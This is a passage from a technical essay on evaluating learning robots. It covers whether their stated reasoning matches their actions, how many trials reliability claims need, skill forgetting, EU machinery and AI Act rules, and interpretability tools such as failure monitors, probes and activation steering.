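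The text therefore influenced this robot's actions but didn't fully determine them. Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal rate, but the actual gap was 38 points. In three other groups of tasks, where more of the goal was clear from the scene, wrong reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. The same robot can thus depend heavily on its stated reasons in one task and very little in another.

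Tests of driving models have given conflicting results. In *GridDriver* (2026), text affected the planned path even when it contradicted the camera images. An inserted hazard warning shortened the path even when there was no hazard, and a message that the way was clear lengthened it even when something blocked the road. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), the plans did not match the explanations. Two models' explanations correctly said that the car had to wait at a red light, but after a small change to the written record of the car's recent movement, their plans had it drive off.

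Developers can also check whether the text and the action agree, which doesn't require them to change anything. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements a "faithfulness gap". In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps at five points, from the description of the scene to the planned path. A model trained on human driving passed all five checks in only 27.7% of about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61.4%.

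Google's Gemini model judged the consistency, and the program that supplied the reward had learned from Gemini's judgements. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to match those judgements rather than from greater consistency, although Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of a sample.

The researchers then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. The model trained for consistency responded to the hazard in both its words and its path, with the two properly connected, in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for an existing driving model. The paper describes this difference of two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement.

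Even perfect agreement between a model's stated reasons and its action wouldn't prove that the reasons produced the action. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a consistent explanation but compute its path without using it. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one of them, the explanation or the path, can't be trusted.

A model may also have learned the right answer without acting on it. In *RoboSemanticBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine robot models on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, which the simulated robot had to answer by picking up one of four or ten blocks. To separate knowledge from dexterity, they considered only attempts in which the robot grasped a block. If a robot grasps a block in 80% of attempts and the correct one of four in 20% of attempts, a quarter of its grasps are correct, which is the rate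 expected from guessing.

Most of the models did about as well as guessing or worse. The best, π0.5, picked up the right block in only 32.8% of attempts at easy four-choice arithmetic problems. Language models similar to those inside these robots can answer most such questions, and having a robot reason in words first did not reliably close the gap. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in driving. Models that correctly answered more questions about what would make a car stop or go didn't plan more accurate paths when the situation changed. The study compared only 13 models, so it could have missed a moderate connection.

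An outside teacher can change the scene the robot describes, though she usually can't edit its reasoning or interrupt it halfway. If the robot says it turned left because the wall bends, she can test it where the wall and the other cues indicate different turns. If it mentions a fire extinguisher she had never thought of moving, she can cover the extinguisher and see whether the robot still turns.

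## How many trials a claim needs and how long it holds

Weng and Zhang tested SAIL ten times on each spoken arm and eye command. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how the robot will respond to the next thousand commands, which someone relying on it needs to know.

### What ten attempts can show

A 95% confidence interval describes this range. If many testers computed one the same way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true success rate. The exact method rejects every success rate p that would make the observed result too unlikely, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

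A robot with success rate p gets ten commands out of ten right with a probability of p^10. This falls to 0.025 at p = 0.69, so the interval for ten out of ten runs from 69% to 100%. For nine out of ten, the lower limit is the rate at which a robot would score nine or more only 2.5% of the time:

10p^9(1 − p) + p^10 = 0.025

The solution is p = 0.555. At the upper limit, the robot would score nine or fewer 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p^10 = 0.025 and p = 0.997.

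| Score | SAIL's commands | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | arm up and down, all four eye movements | 69% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | arm left and right, open hand | 55% to 99.7% |
| 8 of 10 | close hand | 44% to 97% |

The differences between the commands could easily be luck. If all ten worked 95% of the time, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded in eight or fewer of its ten trials. A trainer who gives SAIL extra lessons in closing its hand may be working on the wrong command.

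The ten commands together produced 95 correct responses out of 100, which gives an interval of 89% to 98%. This interval is narrower, but it applies only to the average, which would be the same if nine commands always worked and one failed half the time.

Weng and Zhang report success rates for the driving commands without the number of attempts, which makes the rates hard to interpret. "Backward" worked 87.5% of the time, which could mean 7 out of 8 attempts (95% confidence interval 47% to 99.7%) or 70 out of 80 (78% to 94%).

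### The rule of three

Rare failures take far more attempts to rule out. Suppose a robot has a failure rate of p and has just completed n independent trials without failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 0.05 and takes logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

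p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, she can claim a rate below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 50 hours at one minute each. If she plans to allow one failure, she needs about 4,700 trials for the same claim.

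A robot that only just meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a robot that fails once in 10,000 trials has only a 74% chance of passing.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the task. At that rate, a robot that carries 20 cups a day would drop one about every 50 days, and a robot that passes the top of a staircase 20 times a day would fall down it about as often.

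The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the tester makes 3,000 runs in 30 sessions of 100, and the lighting that day determines whether the robot passes or fails every run in a session. She then has only 30 independent results, so the limit is 3/30, or 10%, instead of 0.1%.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If the tester works only in the evening, she will not see how bright windows affect SAIL's cameras. Suppose the robot fails once in 1,000 runs in ordinary light but half the time in strong sunlight, which makes up 5% of its working day. Its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.6%, about 26 times the rate she would estimate from her evening tests.

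Finally, the rule assumes that the robot stays the same, both during the trials and afterwards. A developmental robot breaks this assumption by design.

### How laboratories test robots

Most published tests are far too small to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly.

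*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) is a more careful example. The team, from Toyota Research Institute, studied policies trained on hundreds of tasks, with 50 real attempts for each task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. They aimed for tasks with a success rate of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. At that rate, the 95% interval is 36% to 64% for 50 attempts and 43% to 57% for 200.

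The evaluators running the robots didn't know which policy they were testing. They set up each scene by matching the camera's view to a reference image, then tried every policy on it in random order before moving to the next scene. This keeps changes in the light or an evaluator's hopes from favouring one policy over another.

Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of them. That rate of disagreement hardly matters when comparing a policy that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 80%. But at the same rate, 3,000 attempts would produce about 69 disagreements, while a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts would fail only about three times. A claim of so low a failure rate therefore needs a definition of failure that leaves almost no room for judgement.

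Testing at one site covers few environments. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators chose their own tasks and places, and compared two policies at a time without knowing which was which. More than 600 comparisons of seven policies produced a more accurate ranking than conventional centralised tests did.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, used a similar design on a larger scale, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Since the tasks varied so much, they estimated an ability θ for each policy and a difficulty β for each task:

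probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A policy with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 1 but only a 12% chance at one of difficulty 3. Accounting for difficulty in this way keeps a policy from rising in the ranking just because it got easy tasks.

A robot can rank high and still be unreliable. MolmoAct2 had the best estimated score of the five vision-language-action models in all six task categories, yet it succeeded in 6% to 13% of its attempts. Across all the systems, the success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 for difficulty to 0.4% on those they rated 9 or 10. A care home choosing between two robots can use the ranking, but it needs the success rate on its own tasks to decide whether to use either.

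Nguyen and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks and tested them 25 times per task. They report some results as "100.0 ± 0.0", where the second number is the standard error. The usual formula for this error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0 whenever every attempt succeeds, but the exact 95% confidence interval for 25 successes in 25 attempts is 86% to 100%.

For safety reasons, evaluators stopped testing one policy after a single trial with a drawer and another after nine trials with a microwave. One dangerous movement can be enough to reject a robot, but it may take more than thousands of harmless movements to accept one.

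Two policies can differ in success rate even when their intervals overlap. In a simulated catching task in *DynamicManip* (2026), a policy trained on 10 demonstrations succeeded in 54 of 100 trials (interval 44% to 63%), and one trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 37 of 100 (28% to 47%). The intervals overlap, but a direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the policy trained on more demonstrations was probably worse at catching.

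### Stopping early and using simulation

If a tester finds no clear difference after 20 trials, adding another 20 and testing again raises her risk of a false alarm. If she checks up to five times at equal intervals and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, that risk is about 14% rather than 5%.

Sequential tests account for these repeated checks. STEP, a method by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials, up to a maximum set beforehand. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests.

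Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial progress. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running number X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r1 − r0)

Here r1 and r0 are the new and old robots' scores, ξ is a number the program sets from earlier trials, and all three lie between 0 and 1. If the new robot is no better, this factor averages at most 1, and the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and claim an improvement as soon as X reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false claim.

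If the new robot always finishes the task and the old one always gets halfway, then with ξ at 0.5, each pair of trials multiplies X by 1.25, and X passes 20 after 14 pairs. A test that counted only successes would never distinguish two robots that both always failed, even if one always got further. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size.

Simulation can replace some real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some scenes both in reality and in simulation to measure how far the simulator is off. In the simpler version of their method,

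estimate = average of (real − simulated) in the paired scenes + average of the other simulated scenes

For example, the robot might succeed in 35 of 50 real scenes and in 40 of their simulated copies, so the simulation overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the robot succeeds in 78% of 1,000 further simulated scenes, the estimated success rate in real scenes is 68%.

Badithela and colleagues saved 20% to 25% of the real trials this way. If the simulator often gets individual scenes wrong, the correction is so uncertain that simulation saves nothing. Even a 25% saving would leave 2,250 of the 3,000 real trials needed for a claim of 1 in 1,000.

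### What further learning does to the result

A test result applies only to the learned state that the tester examined. TRI LBM Team note that their intervals describe individual saved policies and do not account for randomness in training, so a second policy trained on the same data might do better or worse. A robot that learns all day will no longer be in the tested state the next day.

More training can damage a skill that already worked. The Toyota team took a policy that had learned many tasks and trained it further on just one of them, turning a cup upside down. Its success rate on that task in simulation fell substantially, to 33.5%. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. This failure disappeared when the team changed the test conditions, so a tester who had tried only the new conditions would have missed it.

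In this case, the robot got worse at the task it was practising. Forgetting in the usual sense means losing an old skill while learning a new one. To measure it, researchers teach a robot K tasks one after another and retest the earlier ones after each new task. If c(k, k) is the success rate on task k right after learning it, and c(j, k) is the rate on the same task after learning a later task j, then

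forgetting of task k = [1/(K − k)] · Σ (c(k, k) − c(j, k))

where the sum runs over all the later tasks. If a robot succeeds at its first task 90% of the time, and then 70%, 60% and 50% of the time after three more tasks, its forgetting score is (20 + 30 + 40)/3 = 30 points.

In 2023, Bo Liu and others built LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which robots memorised positions, for experiments of this kind. They found that robots learned new tasks better when simply trained on each one in turn than when trained with existing lifelong-learning methods. A developer who reports results only on the newest task therefore has little reason to use a method that protects the old ones. In 2025, the TRI LBM Team still listed severe forgetting among the field's open problems.

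In *RoboColosseum*, the policies' ranking without training on new tasks was a poor guide to their ranking after it. A buyer who plans to teach a robot new tasks should therefore not choose one only by how well it performs on delivery. The comparison doesn't measure forgetting, because the policies tested with and without the training started from different saved states.

SAIL stores separate prototypes, so its steering should be less prone to forgetting than a neural network with shared weights, but small risks add up in any system. If each lesson has a 1% chance of breaking a particular skill, the chance that 100 lessons break it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

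### Keeping a result valid

One response is to stop the robot from learning after the test. The result then holds until conditions change, though a worn motor or new furniture can still cause failures. But the robot is no longer developmental if it can't learn. As a compromise, the maker can let a copy of the learned state keep learning from recordings and load it into the robot only after it passes the tests. A nurse then can't see the effect of her lesson until the next release, when she may no longer remember what she taught.

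The maker can also let the robot learn but limit what learning can change. For example, a fixed program between the learned policy and the wheels could cap the speed at 0.3 metres a second, so that no lesson could make the robot drive faster. The limit has to apply to the signals that reach the motors, because corrections can change how a robot moves even when its large network is frozen, as in *FlowDAgger*.

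Engineers already build important safety functions separately, partly because trials could never establish the reliability they need. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related controls, includes a level that requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three million hours without a failure, or 100 robots running day and night for more than three years. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the circuit's design and the known failure rates of its parts. This method works for a switch and a brake but not for a learned policy. A rule like "stay out of bedrooms unless someone asks you in" is also hard to build as a fixed limit, because the program would have to recognise both the bedroom and the request.

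If the robot keeps learning, the maker can rerun a fixed set of tests after each change. Suppose the maker gives the robot 20 attempts every night and raises an alarm if fewer than 17 succeed. A robot with a steady success rate of 95% would set off about six false alarms a year. If its success rate fell to 80%, the test would have a 59% chance of detecting the drop on the first night and a 93% chance of detecting it within three nights.

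The test set must include things the robot already does well. In the microwave task, only a retest of the successful attempts revealed the harm from the spoken correction. Small sets also miss rare faults. If a lesson causes failures in 1% of scenes, a test of 50 randomly chosen scenes misses the fault 61% of the time, and a test of about 300 misses it 5% of the time. Developers who keep adjusting the robot until it passes also need a second test set that they rarely use.

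Monitoring the robot at work requires no extra trials and covers the conditions that matter, but it can detect a fault only after the robot has failed. Suppose a lesson raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the robot does the task 20 times a day. On average, the first failure comes after five days, but there is a 13% chance of seeing none in ten days. That delay is acceptable if the failure is spilled water, but if it is a fall down the stairs, the maker needs a fixed limit or a test before the robot uses what it has learned. Monitoring also depends on staff noticing and reporting failures, which they may do less often once they trust the robot.

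### Records of lessons

To find out why a robot has changed, someone has to know what it experienced. This is difficult under Michigan State University's rule that a developmental program must discard its raw sensory data, because nobody can then reconstruct a lesson from the robot's memory. The university's page describes the rule as part of learning step by step, since storing all the data and retraining on it later would be impractical.

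The requirement applies to the program, so it doesn't stop a person from keeping a separate record. Weng's group used recordings of SAIL's corridor lessons in its simulated tests. At one byte per pixel, each pair of SAIL's small images took up 2,400 bytes. Ten pairs a second came to about 86 megabytes an hour, so the robot's 27-gigabyte disks could have held 13 days of continuous images.

Current cameras produce much more data, and in a care home they also record residents. Nguyen and colleagues blur faces and remove other identifying details from their recordings. This protects privacy but could make it impossible to find out, for example, that a robot had learned to obey only one nurse.

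A written log is much smaller. For each lesson, it could include the time and place, the teacher, what she wanted the robot to learn, and which saved copies came before and after. This is enough to choose a copy for a rollback and to suggest which lessons to investigate. To replay a lesson exactly, the maker would also need the sensory data, the robot's state at the start, and the random numbers that determined how it explored. Even then, to show that one lesson caused a fault, the maker would have to retrain the robot without that lesson and test whether the fault disappears.

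### What EU law requires

In the European Union, a robot like the care home's normally counts as machinery. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. According to the testing company Intertek, the 2026 amendments did not change that date. The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which clearly describes a robot that keeps learning in use.

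As adopted in 2023, the regulation requires the maker's risk assessment to cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The requirement to stay within a defined task is awkward for a developmental robot, whose programmer doesn't know its tasks. The maker would have to define the permitted tasks broadly or rely mainly on limits to where and how the robot can move.

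An independent body must assess any machine-learning system that performs a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person. If a fixed sensor and brake do this job and the robot learns only how to carry cups, this requirement doesn't apply. The law therefore gives makers a practical reason to keep learning out of safety functions.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Their makers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' later inputs. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the maker has determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A maker could more plausibly describe such changes by specifying which skills may change, within what limits, and which tests the robot must still pass than by saying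 only that the robot will learn from its users.

Both laws would have applied to many robots, so the EU amended them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amendment moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of products, so the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI built into machinery (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026). Eurogip, a French occupational safety organisation, adds that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the Act. The rules on continued learning therefore don't bind the maker of a care robot just because the robot is a machine, but they may still apply if the robot does something the Act separately lists as high-risk. The high-risk rules for those listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027.

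The change leaves a gap in technical guidance. Before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected that manufacturers could use standards written for the AI Act until machinery had its own AI standards. Until any such standards appear, manufacturers have to assess the risks based on the current state of science and technology. Neither law sets the number of trials a robot must pass or an acceptable failure rate.

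The Machinery Regulation also requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data about their safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for a year, and a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. These rules fit updates sent out by a maker better than a robot memory that changes with every push, and they don't clearly cover a lesson in carrying cups. National authorities can request the records to check that the machine complies, but these provisions don't give a nurse the right to see them to find out what her robot learned last week.

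## Whether to look inside the robot or change it there

A maker can test, log and copy everything a robot has learned without understanding any of it. Roboticists disagree about whether anyone should also examine or change what the robot has learned. Weng raised this question in spring 2013 in the newsletter that Oudeyer edited for a technical committee of the IEEE, an international engineering association. He asked colleagues whether robots that help vulnerable people should develop with closed skulls, as human nurses do.

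### The 2013 exchange

Weng thinks that editing a learned representation by hand damages it, because it is too complex for people to tune. He argues that brain surgery on a nurse who looked after elderly people badly would probably make her more dangerous, whereas she could learn from training on the job. He also claims that the representations of a closed brain are almost optimal, so human adjustments make them worse.

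Michigan State University's page describes Weng's networks as optimal in the narrow sense of maximum likelihood, which roughly means that they fit what they have observed as well as their resources allow. A robot that a visitor has taught to rush could represent that lesson optimally and still be dangerous. The comparison with surgery also leaves out that the robot's maker, unlike a surgeon, can edit a copy of its learned state, test the copy, and delete it if it is worse.

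Adriana Tapus, who works on robots for elderly people, stroke patients and children with autism, wanted engineers to be free to "open the skull at night" to study and improve a robot. She asked how anyone without that access could measure what the robot has learned, follow how it changes, or guarantee that it will behave safely. She took "closed skull" to mean that the robot learns and decides with no human intervention. Weng's version allows a teacher to push, reward and instruct the robot, so her worry that the robot would have to work out alone whom to help, and when, doesn't apply to it. His reply didn't answer her question about measurement, which still applies.

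Yiannis Demiris of Imperial College London, who had used robots in children's hospitals, found that staff need to be able to check how a robot selects its actions, and to step in. He saw two ways to allow this. Staff could find out what the robot knows, and change it, through speech and demonstrations, or they could read and perhaps edit its internal representations. Weng answered that a developmental program is more transparent than the task-specific rules of a traditional robot. But the developmental program is the same however well a robot has been taught, so reading it would not show hospital staff what their own robot has learned.

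Manuel Lopes found the distinction between open and closed skulls unclear and thought that research needs both. Scientists study living brains by recording their electrical activity, stimulating them with magnetic fields, giving drugs and observing behaviour. For robots that assist people, he wanted a human expert to monitor the robot and intervene, either directly inside it or through its inputs, whenever it departs from what a therapist considers appropriate.

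Anthony Morse of Plymouth University agreed that a robot must have a closed skull if the aim is autonomous development. But someone who wants to help patients has a different aim, and hand-designed machines were already helping nurses lift patients. He thought most closed-skull methods had not got beyond toy problems. He also pointed out that the designer's assumptions are a matter of degree. A closed skull doesn't keep them out, because even the choice of sensors shapes what a robot can learn. Weng replied that his network had learned to find and recognise several objects against cluttered backgrounds. This is a fair answer about vision, but looking after a patient takes much more than recognising objects.

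Yoonsuck Choe of Texas A&M University gave a different argument for keeping the skull closed. To decode a nerve cell, a scientist compares its activity with what the animal is looking at. The brain can't make this comparison because it has no separate view of the outside world. It can learn what its signals mean only by moving and registering how they change. A robot that learns all its life keeps changing its internal states, so a person who has decoded them will have to start again, while the robot can keep track of their meaning by moving. Choe concluded that people could intervene inside the robot but would find it tedious and laborious. Weng agreed and added that it would do damage.

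Weng counted only Choe as a supporter and admitted that he had got "little support". He conceded, however, that he favours visualising a robot's representations if the purpose is to improve the developmental programs of future robots, because people write those programs by hand anyway. His reservation is about tuning the representations of the robot itself.

### Reading and writing

That concession separates reading the robot's internal representation from writing to it, which Weng's group had not always done. Weng and Zhang's version of the closed-skull rule excludes both, but Zhang and Weng (2010) defined "skull-closed" as having no need for a human to alter the representation by hand, which concerns only writing. Lopes's examples from brain research also include both, since recording electrical activity is reading, while magnetic stimulation and drugs are closer to writing.

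Weng's argument about damage applies only to writing, since reading a saved copy doesn't change the robot. The case against reading is that people may misunderstand what they find, that its meaning may shift, as Choe argued, and that it may reveal private details about the people the robot lives with. Reading can also lead to indirect writing. If a maker keeps giving the robot lessons until some internal signal looks right, the maker has shaped the representation to suit the signal without editing anything, and the signal is no longer an independent check.

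People monitored SAIL's speech learning on a screen, which may have let them look inside the robot. Weng and Zhang show the screen's window once during a lesson and once afterwards, but don't explain what it displayed. It could have been part of SAIL's internal representation or only the commands SAIL was recognising, so the screen doesn't prove that the group looked inside.

In 2013, nobody in the exchange could cite much evidence about what researchers would find inside a capable robot. Researchers have since examined the internals of many vision-language-action models. These models differ from Weng's networks, and their weights stay fixed in most of the experiments, but researchers can still use them to test some of the claims.

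### Predicting failure from inside and outside

One practical test of reading a robot's internal state is whether it warns of failure earlier or better than watching the robot's behaviour does. Researchers often score such warnings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a monitor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed attempt than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

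*SAFE* (2025) trained a small network to predict failure from the activations in a robot model's last layer, which are the numbers that layer computes as the model runs. It tested this monitor on simulated tasks that were not used to train it. The table compares one version of the monitor with the best action-based method in each setting.

| Robot model and test environment | Internal activations | Best method using actions |
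|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The internal monitor scores higher in two rows of the table, and the action-based methods score higher in the other two. The monitor averages 0.78. The action-based methods average 0.75, even though the table uses the best of them for each row, which favours them. Reading the internal state therefore helped only slightly overall.

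The action-based methods in the table also need more access than an outside teacher has. They either sample ten possible actions from the model at each step and measure how much these differ, or compare its successive plans. A person standing next to the robot sees only the one movement it makes. Generating ten actions took π0 about 1.5 times as long as generating one, and π0-FAST about 2.2 times as long, whereas the internal monitor added less than a millisecond.

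In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) made a comparison closer to the teacher's position. They ran OpenVLA 1,400 times in simulated scenes, each altered in one of seven ways, such as by moving the camera or changing the light, and 649 attempts failed. They then compared monitors after the robot had carried out 60 of a maximum of 220 actions.

| Information the monitor used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
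| Actions carried out | 0.776 |
| Actions and the instruction | 0.813 |
| Internal activations | 0.806 |
| Actions and internal activations | 0.850 |

Someone outside the robot would know the instruction and could roughly reconstruct the robot's actions by measuring how its arm moves. The evidence here suggests that they can predict failure about as well as someone who reads only the activations. Combining the activations with the actions and instruction predicts failure better than using either source alone.

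Even the best of these monitors would be a nuisance in a care home. At the 60th action, it flagged 71% of the attempts that would fail and 12.5% of those that would succeed. If a robot normally succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, the monitor would catch about seven of the ten failures and raise about 11 false alarms. If the robot instead stopped as soon as the risk score crossed the limit, at any point up to the 60th action, the monitor would catch about eight failures but interrupt about 46 attempts that would have succeeded. Zhu and colleagues calculated these rates from recordings of one model in simulation, without letting the monitor stop any attempts.

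Both monitors learned from recorded failures, which are hard to collect for accidents such as a fall down the stairs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the need for recorded failures by measuring how far the robot's activations lie from those produced by its training data and whether its successive plans agree. Distance alone could be misleading in a robot that keeps learning, because the robot may be able to handle a scene that is new to it.

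These results partly meet Tapus's request. Reading provides a measurement, but scores between 0.73 and 0.85 are far from a guarantee of safe behaviour.

### Knowledge that the robot doesn't use

A reader may want to know what the robot has understood as well as whether it will fail. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations whose weights researchers fit to labelled examples. They might train one to tell whether the instruction was about a cup or a plate.

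Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, examined five vision-language-action models and found that such probes could easily recover the instruction. Yet four of the five models relied less on the instruction than on the camera images whenever the scene alone showed what to do. On one group of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.2% of the time with the proper instruction and 96% of the time with an empty one. On another group, where the scene did not show the goal, removing the instruction cut success from 98.8% to 12%. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is in the robot, but the robot may be acting on something else.

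To find out what information guides a robot's actions, researchers have to change its activations and watch the result. Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it did one task. They gave it a different task in a new scene and replaced its activations at every step with those from the first task. A robot that had stored the first task as a goal, such as "pick up the cup", might look for a cup in the new scene, while one that had stored a path would repeat the old movements.

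π0.5 repeated the movements from task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, where 50% would mean that the movements resembled those of A no more often than those of B. On a real robot arm, the researchers moved a block 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations in place, the arm closed its gripper at the old position in all 50 attempts, on the wrong block or on empty air.

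Grant and colleagues conclude that the models bind their movements to fixed coordinates, but their experiment supports this less strongly than the figure of 99.6% suggests. They overwrote two late layers in the part of π0.5 that generates movements. These layers are so close to the output that the old activations might reproduce the old path even if earlier layers had correctly represented the new scene. The evidence is stronger when combined with behavioral tests by Zhou and colleagues, in which unaltered robots also reached for an object's usual place after someone had moved it. Those tests revealed the weakness without access to the model's internals. The internal experiments add an explanation of where the weakness arises and show that its strength varies between models.

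A tester can also search for signals without deciding beforehand what to look for, by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports some features associated with "state hallucination", in which the robot acts on a false picture of the situation, and others that became strongly active when the robot was successfully carrying out or completing part of a task. If a feature of the first kind becomes active in a care robot near a glass door, the door may be misleading the robot, a possibility the tester might never have thought of. She can then cover the door and see what the robot does.

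### Steering a robot by changing its activations

Some researchers change activations in order to control the robot. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that part of each network layer produces a weighted sum:

output = f1·w1 + f2·w2 + ... + fm·wm

Each w is a fixed list of numbers belonging to one artificial neuron, and each f is how active that neuron is at the moment. Because these models were built from language models, the researchers could translate each w into the words it makes most likely. They selected groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose words related to "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a fixed value. If a neuron's activity is normally 0.5 and the researchers fix it at 10, it contributes 20 times as much.

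In simulation, the arm moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" neurons switched on than with the "slow" ones, and up to 148.54% farther in some settings. This is evidence against the strongest version of Weng's claim, because people chose these neurons by hand and the change went in the direction they intended. But distance moved measures control, and a robot that moves farther doesn't necessarily do its task better. The size of the effect also varied widely, so steering is a poor way to enforce a speed limit.

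Other edits have severely impaired robots' performance, as Weng would have predicted. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 positions it uses to plan its movements, reconstructed them with a sparse autoencoder, and put the reconstruction back into the model. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation in the averaged activations, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had blurred the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Keeping the 50 positions separate preserved the robot's behaviour, while another model, SmolVLA, worked about equally well either way. Someone editing a model can't assume that a small numerical change will have a small effect on behaviour, or that an edit that is safe in one model is safe in another.

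The strength of an edit also matters, and developers can easily fool themselves when choosing it. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a comparison with an existing steering method, for which the researchers ran 30 episodes per setting and then picked the best strength for each task. Weng's criticism of reporting only the luckiest network applies here. If the robot's true success rate is 50% at each of five strengths, the best score from 30 episodes per strength will still average about 61%.

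*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces the fixed strength with a controller that adjusts the activations as the robot works. The controller learns by reinforcement to make the intended change and complete the task. This addresses the problem that an edit can help at one moment and do harm at the next. It also adds a second learned system to the robot, which someone has to test as well.

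### After further training

These monitors, probes and edits are fitted to one trained state of one model. A developmental robot's next lesson changes that state, so Choe's objection is the most relevant to such a robot.

Häon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how quickly internal meanings change. They compared π0-FAST before and after further training on DROID, a large set of robot recordings. By far the biggest changes were in the symbols the model uses for movements. Words that were common in the new instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent among the neurons' meanings. This suggests that a group of "slow" neurons might still mean "slow" after such training, but switching them on may not have the same effect, because the movements they influence also changed.

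A probe can fail without warning if later lessons change the activations it measures. Suppose a probe measures activity along one direction in the space of activations. It reads 1 when the robot recognises a bedroom, and an alarm sounds when the reading is above 0.6. If later lessons rotate the direction the robot uses for bedrooms by 30 degrees, the reading drops to cos 30° ≈ 0.87 and the alarm still works. After a rotation of 60 degrees, the reading is 0.5 and the alarm does not sound, although the robot recognises bedrooms as well as before.

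The maker can notice this only by checking the probe against scenes whose content people already know. By the rule of three, the probe has to detect about 60 bedrooms without a miss before the maker can claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 20. Repeating this test after every lesson is impractical. Choe's argument therefore doesn't rule out looking inside the robot, but it does support reading saved copies at fixed intervals and distrusting any reading older than the last update.

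### Deciding what to test, read or repair

The decision can start from the claim that someone wants to make about the robot, because different claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| "It spills fewer than one cup in 20 on this route." | Outside tests, about 60 runs without a spill |
| "It steers by the walls, not by the poster." | Outside probes that separate the two cues |
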